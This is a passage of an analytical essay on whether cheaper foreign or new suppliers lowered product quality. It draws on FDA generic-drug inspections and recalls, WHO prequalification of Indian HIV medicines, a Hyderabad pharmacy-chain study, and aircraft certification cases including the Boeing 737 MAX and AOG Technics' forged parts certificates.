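ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study* (2025) describes the objections of the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drugmakers and called the study "ill-researched". Adverse event reports don't prove that a drug caused the event or show how many patients took it safely, and several people may report the same event. The study partly makes up for the missing patient count by adjusting for sales, and its matching removes differences between active ingredients.

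The alliance also pointed out that companies file reports under a drug's approval number, not under the name of the factory. If one approval covers two factories, researchers may link a report to the wrong one. Ball argued that such random errors would tend to hide a difference between countries rather than create one, but the errors may not be random. Dinesh Thakur, a drug safety campaigner who defended the study, said that manufacturers submit a large share of the reports. If Indian companies reported more thoroughly than American ones, the Indian drugs would look more dangerous than they were.

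Any such bias would have to affect old drugs but not new ones. That is possible, since the cheapest versions of old drugs may go to poorer or sicker patients, but cost-cutting seems the simpler explanation. The result may also be out of date. Thakur said the study covered one of the worst periods for Indian drugmakers, when the FDA was blocking exports from dozens of factories.

Even if Indian-made drugs did cause more harm on average, a factory's country would be a poor guide to the quality of its drugs. John Gray, a co-author of the study, said in the news release that there were "good manufacturers in India" and "bad manufacturers in the U.S." He did not want to end foreign production.

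The study also compares factories with one another, so it cannot show whether cheap imports made American producers less careful. It suggests that drugs became less safe on average as production moved abroad, much as airbag inflators did when carmakers switched to Takata.

### Heparin, Ranbaxy and valsartan

Heparin is a blood thinner used in surgery and kidney dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. By 2007 much of the raw material came from small Chinese workshops, and pig disease had made it scarce and expensive. Someone in the supply chain mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a much cheaper substance made by chemically altering a material from animal cartilage.

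The adulterant also slows clotting, so it could pass the standard test, which measured how well a sample prevented clots but did not identify its molecules. In some patients it caused severe allergic-type reactions and a sudden drop in blood pressure. Baxter, the American company that sold much of the contaminated heparin, recalled it in early 2008. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter's ingredient because staff had confused the plant with one with a similar name.

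Teasdale and his co-authors put the American death toll from adulterated heparin at 149, while Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann put it at 238 in a 2026 New England Journal of Medicine article. Many heparin patients are already seriously ill, so it is hard to say how many of them the adulterant killed. Regulators responded by requiring tests that identify the molecules themselves, which detect this particular fraud.

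Ranbaxy, once among India's largest drugmakers, gave regulators false records. To learn how long a drug keeps, a company must store samples at a set temperature and humidity and test them at intervals over months or years. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests within days of each other but reported them as months apart, and it kept some samples in a refrigerator, where drugs decay more slowly. Thakur discovered while working at Ranbaxy that the company had invented data, and he told the FDA in 2005.

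In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs and false statements, and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. By 2018 the company no longer existed (Counterview, 2025). Nobody has produced a reliable count of the patients it harmed, and harm from weak pills is easy to miss.

Some valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, was contaminated with NDMA, which probably causes cancer in people, though the drug's makers are not known to have faked anything. In 2011, Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied the active ingredient to many drugmakers, changed its process to raise its yield and cut costs. The new process used a solvent that can break down into dimethylamine. A later step used nitrite to destroy a leftover chemical, and nitrite reacts with dimethylamine to form NDMA. Routine purity tests did not cover NDMA. It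 was discovered in 2018, after a customer noticed an unexplained signal in a test for leftover solvents.

The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of contaminated valsartan every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer among them. European regulators put the figure at one in about 3,000. Teasdale and his co-authors applied both estimates to the 12 million recalled bottles of valsartan and related drugs. If each bottle lasted a month, they would have treated 250,000 people for four years and caused between 31 and 83 cancers. This estimate is too high for the recalled bottles, since not all of them were contaminated at the maximum level, but it leaves out the pills patients took in the years before the recall.

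### Inspections at home and abroad

FDA inspectors usually arrive at American drug factories without warning. Foreign factories have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Inspectors needed time to get visas and arrange travel, and factories could use that time to clean up or tidy their records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign plants in the previous five years, partly because of the pandemic.

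The FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports that by May 2024, 94 of the 114 trial inspections in India and 16 of the 28 in China were unannounced.

Ball and his colleagues compared Indian plants' results in the trial with their results in earlier, announced inspections. The odds of the worst grade, "Official Action Indicated", rose by nearly 250% when inspectors came without notice. A plant with a 10% chance of that grade with notice would have about a 28% chance without it. Because each plant was compared with itself, the rise can't be explained by the trial covering worse factories, but some plants may have deteriorated since the last visit, or the FDA may have chosen them because of new suspicions.

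This finding also weakens one of the Indian industry's arguments. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance said that the share of inspections of Indian companies ending in the worst grade had fallen from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, below the global figure of 14%. Factories may have improved, but those given notice of inspections may also have become better at preparing for them.

In May 2025, the FDA said it would make unannounced foreign inspections much more common. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had time to prepare. It also planned to clarify its rules on inspectors refusing hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

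*Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by FDA officials Miller and Zeta, gives figures for the agency's offices in India and China. The 2026 figures cover only part of the fiscal year, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Unannounced | Approximate number unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 |
| India, 2026 (part) | 76 | 87% | 66 |
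| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 |
| China, 2026 (part) | 114 | 61% | 70 |

In India, the share of unannounced inspections nearly doubled, but their number had only just passed the previous year's total. An FDA official later confirmed that the agency made more unannounced inspections in both India and China in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, according to *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Staff shortages may limit further growth. In 2025, RAPS described high staff turnover at the FDA and a backlog that included more than 340 factories in the two countries.

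### When a ban would cause a shortage

When the FDA bans a foreign factory's exports to the United States, it sometimes exempts some of the factory's drugs. In 2022, inspectors at a Sun Pharma plant in western India found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, and records showing that the plant had sent "blackish" contaminated vials to the United States. The FDA banned the plant's exports but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. *Threat in your medicine cabinet* (Cenziper, Rose and colleagues, 2025), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the FDA had given such exemptions to more than 20 factories since 2013, covering at least 150 drugs or ingredients.

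Two factories of another Indian company, Intas, received more than 50 exemptions in 2023. Inspectors had found that workers at one of them poured acid on testing records. Schulman and Kellermann write that the FDA hesitated to cut Intas off because it was one of only two companies supplying the American market with cisplatin, an important cancer drug. Intas's failed inspection set off a cisplatin shortage that lasted months.

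If 2% of such a plant's vials are defective, a ban keeps out 49 good vials for every bad one. A cancer patient with no alternative may be worse off without the drug than with a small risk of a bad dose. The FDA had already seen shortages of more than 200 medicines follow when it became tougher on foreign factories after the heparin deaths.

The FDA required extra checks on the exempted drugs, sometimes by an independent laboratory. But current and former inspectors told Cenziper and colleagues that these checks still depended on companies that had been banned partly for supplying unreliable test results. The FDA did not routinely test the drugs itself. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre for more than two decades, said that testing was expensive and budgets were tight, and that telling the public would have caused "some kind of frenzy". The FDA first mentioned the exemptions in its yearly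 shortage report to Congress in 2024, in a footnote.

ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three of the factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. There were also complaints about other companies' versions of some of these drugs, and nobody has established whether the exempted versions caused more harm. The FDA could have looked for a pattern in the complaints but did not.

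Exemptions also weaken the incentive to repair a factory. They protect sales of drugs that have few other suppliers, so a company with little competition has less to fear from a ban. ProPublica reported that inspectors returned to the Sun plant in June 2025 and found problems "practically identical" to those they had recorded 11 years earlier. The FDA kept both the ban and exemptions from it in place.

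Leniency may prolong the shortages it is meant to prevent, since the FDA attributes more than 60% of generic shortages to quality problems. The agency helped create its own dilemma by giving Sun more than 250 approvals for generics from the late 2000s onwards, while the company was accumulating violations. Woodcock said the FDA feared lawsuits if it refused new drugs because of a company's past conduct.

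### What cheap generics gave patients

Generics fill more than 90% of American prescriptions but account for less than 13% of spending on prescription drugs, according to the FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026). The agency estimates that generics saved more than $3 trillion over the past decade, and argues that lower prices help patients keep taking their medicines, which is itself a gain in health. Teasdale and his co-authors thought the cancer risk from contaminated blood pressure drugs was low compared with the drugs' life-saving benefit.

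Most generics also do well in independent tests. Valisure tested 228 products, covering 13 essential medicines, for the Department of Defense. It measured carcinogens, toxic elements, bacterial toxins, the dose and how fast the product dissolved. An expert panel rated 166 products (73%) green (no quality concerns), 27 (12%) yellow and 35 (15%) red (major concerns). Other laboratories confirmed the red results. All seven magnesium sulfate products were green, but so were only four of the 12 versions of tacrolimus, which keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. A red rating does not necessarily mean that a product breaks FDA rules, and the percentages are not weighted by how many patients take each product.

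By June 2026 Valisure had tested the products of 359 suppliers across 25 drugs, with almost the same results. It found no link between price and quality, although the price comparison in its summary covers only potassium chloride. If the same is true of other drugs, buyers could get better drugs for the same money, but they also pay careful manufacturers no more than careless ones.

American factories have failed too. In 2009, federal marshals seized drugs from a Detroit plant that Sun had acquired, after inspectors found metal scrapings in its diabetes medicine. In 2012, steroid injections from a pharmacy in Massachusetts gave patients fungal meningitis and killed more than 60 people. RAPS's *US FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US* reports more recent FDA warnings to plants in all three countries. American companies also own some of the banned factories that ProPublica lists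 as having received exemptions, including sites belonging to Viatris and to a Pfizer subsidiary.

### Publishing locations and quality scores

In 2022 a National Academies committee that included Ball recommended printing the country of manufacture and a quality rating on drug labels. The FDA already scores factories for risk to decide which ones to inspect. But it removes drug names from inspection reports before releasing them, according to *We Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made* (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026). ProPublica sued the agency for documents and built a tool that lets patients look up where their generics came from.

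Ball and his colleagues tested the committee's idea on thousands of consumers and pharmacists, who chose between drugs with different labels. When the label gave only the country, they strongly preferred American drugs to Indian and Chinese ones. When it also gave a quality rating out of five stars, they chose a five-star Indian or Chinese drug over a three-star American one. A label that names only the country would therefore hurt good Indian factories along with bad ones, as Akerlof's analysis of buyers who judge by an average would predict. The choices were made in an experiment, though, and people might choose differently if the better drug cost more or their insurer did not cover it.

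Large buyers can use quality scores without waiting for new labels, much as aid agencies rely on the World Health Organization's prequalification of medicines. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, refuses to buy certain generics unless an independent laboratory has certified them. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether its patients suffer less harm or its suppliers have improved. Clark-Joseph asked senators to support a bill that would make quality scores part of military purchasing.

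Critics worry that avoiding low-rated makers would raise prices or cause shortages. Teasdale and his co-authors looked for both effects after the recalls of valsartan and related drugs. Between early 2018 and early 2021, prices in that group rose by 7%, compared with 13% for another group of blood pressure drugs without such recalls. Use of the recalled group also grew faster. This is encouraging for drugs with many manufacturers, but it is little evidence about a drug like cisplatin, with only two.

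The European Union already requires companies to check Indian and Chinese medicines again after they arrive. The FDA took a similar step in November 2026. Roy (2026), in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*, reports that the agency will buy more drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers, test them and post the results online. The agency has not said how many drugs it will test or what will happen to companies whose drugs do badly. In December, pharmacists still did not know whether the programme covered prescription drugs, over-the-counter drugs or both, according to NCPA's *Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program* (2026).

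The generics industry's trade association, AAM, supports more unannounced inspections abroad but opposes broad, untargeted testing. AAM (2026) argues that tests using unapproved methods could produce misleading results. This concern is fair because a false alarm could drive patients away from a sound drug, but the FDA could address it by using approved methods and repeating any test that a product fails. The results will also need to identify the manufacturer clearly, because the name on a pill bottle is sometimes a distributor's or repackager's.

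## Low-cost HIV medicines and Indian pharmacy chains

Indian companies that sell generics to American pharmacies, including Ranbaxy, have also made most of the HIV medicines that aid agencies buy for poor countries. These medicines became far cheaper after 2000, but nearly all the ones investigators later sampled met quality standards.

By 2000, antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, had made AIDS a manageable disease in rich countries. 't Hoen, Hogerzeil and colleagues (2014) write in *A quiet revolution in global public health* that treatment then cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year and reached only one in a thousand Africans with HIV.

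### Cipla's offer

In February 2001 Cipla, a drugmaker in Mumbai, offered a combination of three HIV drugs to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. MSF put the American price of the same combination at about $10,400. Cipla's head, Yusuf Hamied, told the International Herald Tribune that Cipla would lose about $150 a patient at $350 and break even at $600. According to MSF's *Progress Reported on Implementation of Offer for More Affordable Anti-AIDS Drug* (2001), any developing country's government could soon buy at $600 with no limit on time or quantity.

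Brand-name companies cut their prices within months. The 2001 figures below come from *Accessing ARVs*, a price survey for MSF (Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues, 2001), and the 2008 figures come from *A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010).

| Yearly price of the combination | Lowest brand-name price | Indian generic price |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | $10,439 | none on offer |
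| August–September 2001 | $712 | $295–354 |
| 2008 | $331 | $74 |

Competition was not the only cause, since activists and governments were also pressing the brand-name companies. By 2008, the cheap combination was no longer the best treatment. Newer combinations with milder side effects cost $246 to $309 from Indian makers, more than three times as much.

The Indian company Cipla improved on the incumbents' products in one respect, by putting three HIV drugs into one tablet. Patients took it twice a day instead of swallowing six separate pills. A simpler routine makes missed doses less likely, and missed doses allow the virus to become resistant. Three different companies had developed the drugs, and each combined only its own products. Cipla could combine all three because India did not yet grant patents on medicines.

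### How the WHO and the FDA checked the drugs

Most international buyers doubted that Indian regulators could vouch for these tablets. The World Health Organization (WHO) had recent reason for concern because in 1999 it received the results of a small South African study of combination tablets for tuberculosis. Simple tests showed that the tablets contained rifampicin, their most important ingredient, but more sophisticated tests showed that a patient's gut would not absorb the rifampicin in six of the ten samples. Ten samples are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the study showed that a tablet could pass a routine test and still not work.

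The WHO began its prequalification programme in March 2001. It publishes a list of medicines it wants to assess, and any company that makes a listed medicine can apply. The manufacturer submits a dossier with data on the purity of the ingredients, how well the product keeps in a tropical climate, and whether it reaches the blood as well as the original drug. An international team reviews the dossier. If the team is satisfied, inspectors visit the factory and, where necessary, the laboratory that ran the blood tests. The WHO then adds the product, as made at that factory, to a public list.

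The first list, in April 2002, had 41 HIV-related products. The brand-name companies' trade association questioned whether the checks were strict enough, and the American government at first bought only brand-name HIV drugs. Randall Tobias, who ran its AIDS programme and had led the drugmaker Eli Lilly, said "nobody really knows" whether the generic combinations were equivalent to the originals.

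In May 2004 the FDA offered its own route. A company could apply for approval as if it meant to sell the drug in the United States, even if American patents prevented the sale. If the drug met every American standard, the FDA gave it "tentative approval", and the aid programme could buy it for use abroad.

*An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program to Register HIV Drugs* (Chahal, Koukounas and colleagues, 2019), a study by FDA staff, covers 260 applications, 94% of them from Indian companies. The FDA turned down 95 applications at least once, most often over manufacturing problems, labelling or failed factory inspections. Of those 95, 52 won approval after the companies dealt with the FDA's objections, and companies withdrew another 23. The FDA's review therefore led some companies to correct problems, as well as certifying firms that were already careful, although some of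 the corrections concerned only labels.

### What samples from the field showed

The WHO also sampled medicines in use, because a good dossier does not guarantee good tablets years later. In 2005 its teams collected 394 samples of HIV drugs in seven African countries and sent them to the Swiss regulator's laboratory. WHO (2007) reports that seven samples (1.8%) failed and that none of the faults posed a serious risk to patients. Two had poor labels, one contained a broken tablet, one had slightly too much active ingredient, and three did not break up or dissolve properly.

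The teams visited only official suppliers and clinics around capital cities, so they would have missed fakes in street markets. They also did not test absorption in patients. Only 53% of the samples were on the WHO's list, so the list cannot fully explain the result.

A later WHO survey covered only listed HIV drugs. Quamed's *Survey of the quality of selected antiretroviral medicines circulating in five African countries* reports that one of 126 samples failed (0.8%). *Pharmaceutical Equivalence of Distributed Generic Antiretroviral (ARV) in Asian Settings* reports that all 42 batches tested in Thailand and Vietnam in 2015, 17 of them Indian-made, met the standard.

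Malaria medicines did much worse. In *One-third of antimalarial medicines tested in six African countries fail* (2011), the WHO reported that almost 30% of its samples were substandard, and that 11.6% were far enough from the standard to be likely to harm patients. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which only three of 83 prequalified products failed, compared with 29 of 48 others. Careful companies may be more likely to apply for prequalification, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference. But a buyer who chose only prequalified products would still have avoided most of the bad medicines.

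### The removals of 2004

The WHO had accepted the early absorption studies largely from documents, but in 2004 it began inspecting the laboratories that companies had hired to run them. A Mumbai laboratory had not followed international rules when it tested two of Cipla's drugs in 2001, and the WHO removed both from its prequalification list on 27 May 2004. aidsmap's *WHO removes Cipla AZT, 3TC products from prequalification list* reports that there was no direct evidence that the drugs were bad. MSF still put its supplies of both drugs on hold, and Cipla offered customers full refunds.

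Ranbaxy's case looked worse. Three of its HIV drugs came off the list in August, and it withdrew the rest in November. aidsmap quoted the WHO as finding "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and the results it had received. The WHO found this unreliable data the year before an employee told the FDA about Ranbaxy's wider fraud. Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list* reports that Hetero, another Indian company, also withdrew six drugs that November after checking its own laboratories.

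The WHO advised patients to switch to other listed products, but to keep taking the removed ones if they had no alternative, since going without treatment was riskier. The FDA reasoned similarly when it exempted drugs from import bans. Unlike the FDA, the WHO announced the problem at once, and the companies had to repeat the studies before their drugs could return to the list. The WHO relisted Cipla's drugs on 30 November, after inspecting the new studies (UN News' *UN health agency reinstates two de-listed AIDS antiretroviral drugs* (2004)). Seven of Ranbaxy's returned the following year, according to aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list*.

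Opponents of the programme took the removals as proof that it had failed. The Lancet, a medical journal, said they showed that it had "teeth that can bite rapidly". Both were partly right, because patients had been taking drugs with unproven absorption for up to two years, but the WHO had found the fault itself and the companies had corrected it.

### Why a few large buyers mattered

Approval alone cannot explain why the HIV drugs' quality held up, because American pharmacies can also sell only approved generics, and the FDA held the HIV drugs to the same standard. But the buyers were different. An American pharmacy chooses among approved generics by price and usually cannot see which factory is better. The Global Fund (a large international donor) and the United Nations agencies bought in bulk, and mostly bought products that the WHO or a strict national regulator had cleared. *Speeding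 Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* calls WHO prequalification "an essential imprimatur" for companies seeking to sell in bulk to aid agencies. By 2012, 6.5 million of the 8 million people on HIV treatment were taking prequalified drugs.

Suppose a company earns $10 a year on each of 500,000 patients and could save $1 of that per patient by cutting quality in ways buyers can't see. This would save $500,000 a year. If discovery meant losing all its sales for six months, as Cipla did with its two drugs in much of the aid market, the company would lose $2.5 million, so cutting quality would be profitable only if the chance of discovery in a year were below 20%. If discovery instead drove away only 2% of customers for a year, the company would lose $100,000 and would profit from cutting quality even if it were certain to be caught.

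In Shapiro's model, falling prices endanger hidden quality because a firm with a thin margin has little to lose. Large buyers can offset this because a firm that loses one loses many sales at once, but they need other suppliers to turn to. The number of Indian companies selling HIV drugs to donor-funded programmes rose from four in 2003 to ten in 2008, so a buyer could usually drop one of them. The FDA had less freedom with cisplatin because so much of the American supply came from Intas.

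This evidence doesn't prove that HIV medicines are better made than the Indian generics sold in American pharmacies, for which Noh and colleagues found more reports of serious harm. The WHO's surveys and Valisure's American tests measured different things, and nobody has matched harm reports for the two groups.

Strict checks also cost money, and large orders make that cost easier to cover. When Chile required manufacturers to prove that their generics were equivalent to the original drugs, the number of drugs on sale fell by 21% and average prices rose by 13%, according to a study by the economist Juan Pablo Atal and his co-authors. They estimated that consumers still gained, because better drugs replaced worse ones and buyers trusted generics more.

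Cuts in aid since 2025 threaten this arrangement. In January 2025 the United States suspended most foreign aid and gave notice that it would leave the WHO. It soon exempted life-saving HIV treatment from the suspension, but countries can no longer count on donors to pay for their medicines. Governments that take over the buying can still insist on listed products, but those short of money may accept cheaper unlisted ones. A company that sells mainly to such governments has less to fear from being removed from the list. The WHO has also had to reduce its spending, and 't Hoen and colleagues had already described the programme's funding as uncertain in 2014. Any decline in quality would be hard to detect until somebody sampled the medicines again.

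### A pharmacy chain in Hyderabad

Most medicines in India reach patients through small independent shops rather than aid agencies. Bennett and Yin (2014), in *The Market for High-Quality Medicine*, studied what happened to these shops when MedPlus, a cheaper and better competitor, opened nearby. MedPlus was an Indian pharmacy chain that bought directly from manufacturers and sold national brands at 10% below the printed price.

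In 2010 MedPlus named 18 neighbourhoods of Hyderabad where it wanted to open. Over the next year it found suitable premises in only seven. The researchers compared 100 existing pharmacies, some in those seven neighbourhoods and the rest in the other 11 and two similar ones. Where MedPlus opened depended largely on the supply of premises rather than local demand, so the two groups should have changed in similar ways if it had not opened.

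Before and after the openings, researchers posing as customers asked each shop for one of two common antibiotics and let the pharmacist choose the brand. A laboratory in Delhi measured how much of the drug each sample contained, how well it dissolved and whether the tablets weighed the same.

At first, about 97% of samples in both groups met the Indian standard. A year later, the share was unchanged near the new MedPlus shops but had fallen by about five percentage points elsewhere. *The Market for High-Quality Medicine* (Bennett and Yin, 2019), the published version, reports this difference as a 5% gain in quality, though competition seems to have prevented a decline. Hotter, more humid weather during the second survey probably caused the decline, since heat and humidity spoil antibiotics.

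Prices at the existing shops fell by 2% relative to the others, too little to rule out chance. The effects were much larger for brands from small local manufacturers, whose quality varies most. The share of good samples among these brands rose by 5 percentage points near MedPlus and fell by 15 elsewhere, while their relative prices fell by 12%. Well-known national brands showed no clear change in quality or price. Only about 30 of roughly 800 samples failed, so the exact size of the quality gain is uncertain.

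UCLA Anderson Review's *Quality and Price* attributes the improvement to a change in the shops' suppliers. A typical shop had bought from eight wholesalers, any of which might store drugs badly or mix in fakes. Shops facing competition from MedPlus concentrated their purchases on fewer wholesalers, which suggests that they were choosing more carefully. They had not installed air conditioning, hired better staff, bought fresher stock or simply moved to national brands.

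Pharmacists could do this because they had dealt with their wholesalers for years and knew roughly which were reliable. Like Hewlett-Packard with its memory chips, they were better judges of quality than the final customer. Competition gave them a reason to use this knowledge, because shops near MedPlus stopped gaining customers while the number of customers at other shops grew by about a quarter over two years. Customers judged quality poorly, but people living near the new shops did notice that local brands had improved.

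MedPlus was a domestic retailer, and the study did not examine imports. It shows one way a cheaper competitor can improve quality that buyers can't see, but it doesn't show that foreign manufacturers have this effect. The result also depended on MedPlus selling good medicine at a low price. A chain that competed on price alone might have led independent shops to buy from worse wholesalers.

Chains don't necessarily improve the rest of a pharmacy's work either. Rosalind Miller's *A smile is most important* (2018) drew on 38 interviews in Bengaluru and found few practical differences between chains and independent shops. Some shops of both kinds had no qualified pharmacist on duty. In her doctoral thesis, Miller found that both handled childhood diarrhoea and suspected tuberculosis similarly badly in most respects.

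## Aircraft and aircraft parts from new suppliers

A drugmaker that failed the WHO's checks could still sell to buyers who did not require them. But airlines in the United States and Europe cannot carry passengers in a type of aircraft that the regulator has not approved, so a cheaper entrant must prove its aircraft are safe before it can win customers there.

### How regulators approve aircraft and parts

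The regulator first approves the design, a step called type certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the European Union. The manufacturer must show, for example, that the wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

The strictest rule is that any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that limit would happen about once in 67 years. But an airliner has many systems that could fail this way, and if 100 of them were at the limit, the fleet would have such a failure about every eight months. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of parts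 and from assumptions about how pilots will react.

The regulator then decides whether the factory can build every aircraft to the approved design. This step is called production approval. For a foreign aircraft, the regulator may accept much of the other country's work, but it still makes its own decision.

A mechanic cannot see whether a turbine blade received the right heat treatment or how many flights it has made. Each spare part therefore comes with a release certificate (EASA Form 1 in Europe, FAA Form 8130-3 in America), in which an approved organisation vouches for it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Suspected Unapproved Parts*, treats a part as suspect if either the part or its paperwork raises doubts.

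### Airbus and computer flight controls

French and West German companies founded Airbus in 1970, with their governments' support, to compete with Boeing and other American makers. Its first aircraft, the A300, initially sold poorly. In 1977 Airbus let Eastern Air Lines, a large American airline, use four A300s rent-free for six months. The planes burned much less fuel than Eastern's Lockheed jets, and the airline ordered 23. European government loans helped Airbus afford such terms. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of this support was illegal, and that Boeing had received illegal subsidies too.

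The FAA had certified the A300 before Eastern tried it, so the generous terms did not make Airbus's safety check any easier. With the A320, which entered service in 1988, Airbus went further than the rules required. On most earlier airliners, mechanical links connected the pilot's controls to the hydraulics that moved the wing and tail surfaces. The A320's controls instead send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees, raising its nose more than 30 degrees or flying so slowly that the wings lose their lift (a stall). This lets a pilot trying to clear a mountain pull the stick all the way back without stalling.

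Airbus's accident statistics divide jets into four generations. They show roughly 3 fatal accidents per million flights for the first generation, from the 1950s, and 0.7 for the second. The rate was about 0.2 for the third, which introduced cockpit screens and computer navigation, and 0.1 for the fourth, whose computers keep the aircraft within safe limits.

Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, because all its current models belong to the fourth generation, while it puts Boeing's 737 in the third. The generations also flew mostly in different decades, and pilot training, air traffic control and collision warnings improved over that time. Boeing's statistics show similar fatal accident rates for the A320 family and the 737 models of the late 1990s, which lack such computers. The computers therefore probably explain only part of the difference between the last two generations.

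The new cockpits also introduced new kinds of error. In 1992 an A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably tried to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330, and the computers stopped protecting it against a stall. The crew then stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

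Boeing adopted computer flight controls for its 777, which entered service in 1995, but let pilots override the computer's limits by pushing or pulling harder. Competition from Airbus was probably one reason Boeing adopted the technology, although military aircraft already used it and Boeing might have adopted it anyway. Boeing kept the older controls on the 737.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of the A320 with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. A month later Boeing's board instead approved a 737 with new engines, which became the 737 MAX.

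Airbus was a foreign rival, but its aircraft was not much cheaper than Boeing's, since the two had similar list prices. Boeing hurried because it feared losing sales to a more efficient aircraft, so the case is evidence about competitive pressure in general rather than about low prices.

Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required this training. An investigation by the US House Transportation Committee, published in September 2020, found that the goal of avoiding this training had shaped Boeing's design decisions.

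The MAX's larger engines sat higher and farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, so that the MAX would handle like older 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

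Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 times as often as the "catastrophic" category does. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

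On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A second-hand sensor on the plane was wrong by 21 degrees, and Indonesian investigators concluded that a Florida repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

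The House committee blamed Boeing for making faulty assumptions and concealing information, and the FAA for weak oversight. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything in a new design, so it lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. It therefore depended on people whose employer was racing a competitor, and the committee found that some of them had failed to tell the FAA about problems they knew of.

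In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the agreement, but in November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at their request, under a new deal worth about $1.1 billion. Congress also made certification stricter. According to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), the new requirements significantly delayed the smallest version of the MAX, which the FAA certified only in August 2026. Competition thus raised the legal standard indirectly, after a failure that killed hundreds of people.

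### AOG Technics' forged certificates

A well-designed aircraft can become dangerous if an airline fits bad spare parts. AOG Technics was a small British trader that supplied parts mainly for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports that AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. The parts were worth £6.9 million, an average of about £115 each.

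AOG's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also forged shipping records to make it look as if AOG had bought parts directly from manufacturers, and signed documents and emails with the names of sales and quality managers he had invented.

The fraud came to light when a customer questioned one part's papers. The Serious Fraud Office says an airline contacted Safran, a French company that makes the CFM56 jointly with General Electric, while Insurance Journal (2023) says a maintenance shop raised the doubt. Both descriptions fit TAP, a Portuguese airline with its own engine workshop. Investigators then searched AOG's other paperwork. Aviation Week's *Industry Assessing Scope, Risk Of Unapproved CFM56, CF6 Parts Documentation* gives an early count of 74 false records, 72 of them European forms for CFM56 parts. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed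 by AOG Technics* says that in each case EASA confirmed, the organisation named on the form denied issuing it.

A phone call to the supposed issuer could therefore have exposed the first forgery in 2019, but buyers relied on the certificate for more than four years. After regulators issued alerts, airlines had to ground aircraft, and airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, almost six times what the parts had sold for. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to four years and eight months in prison.

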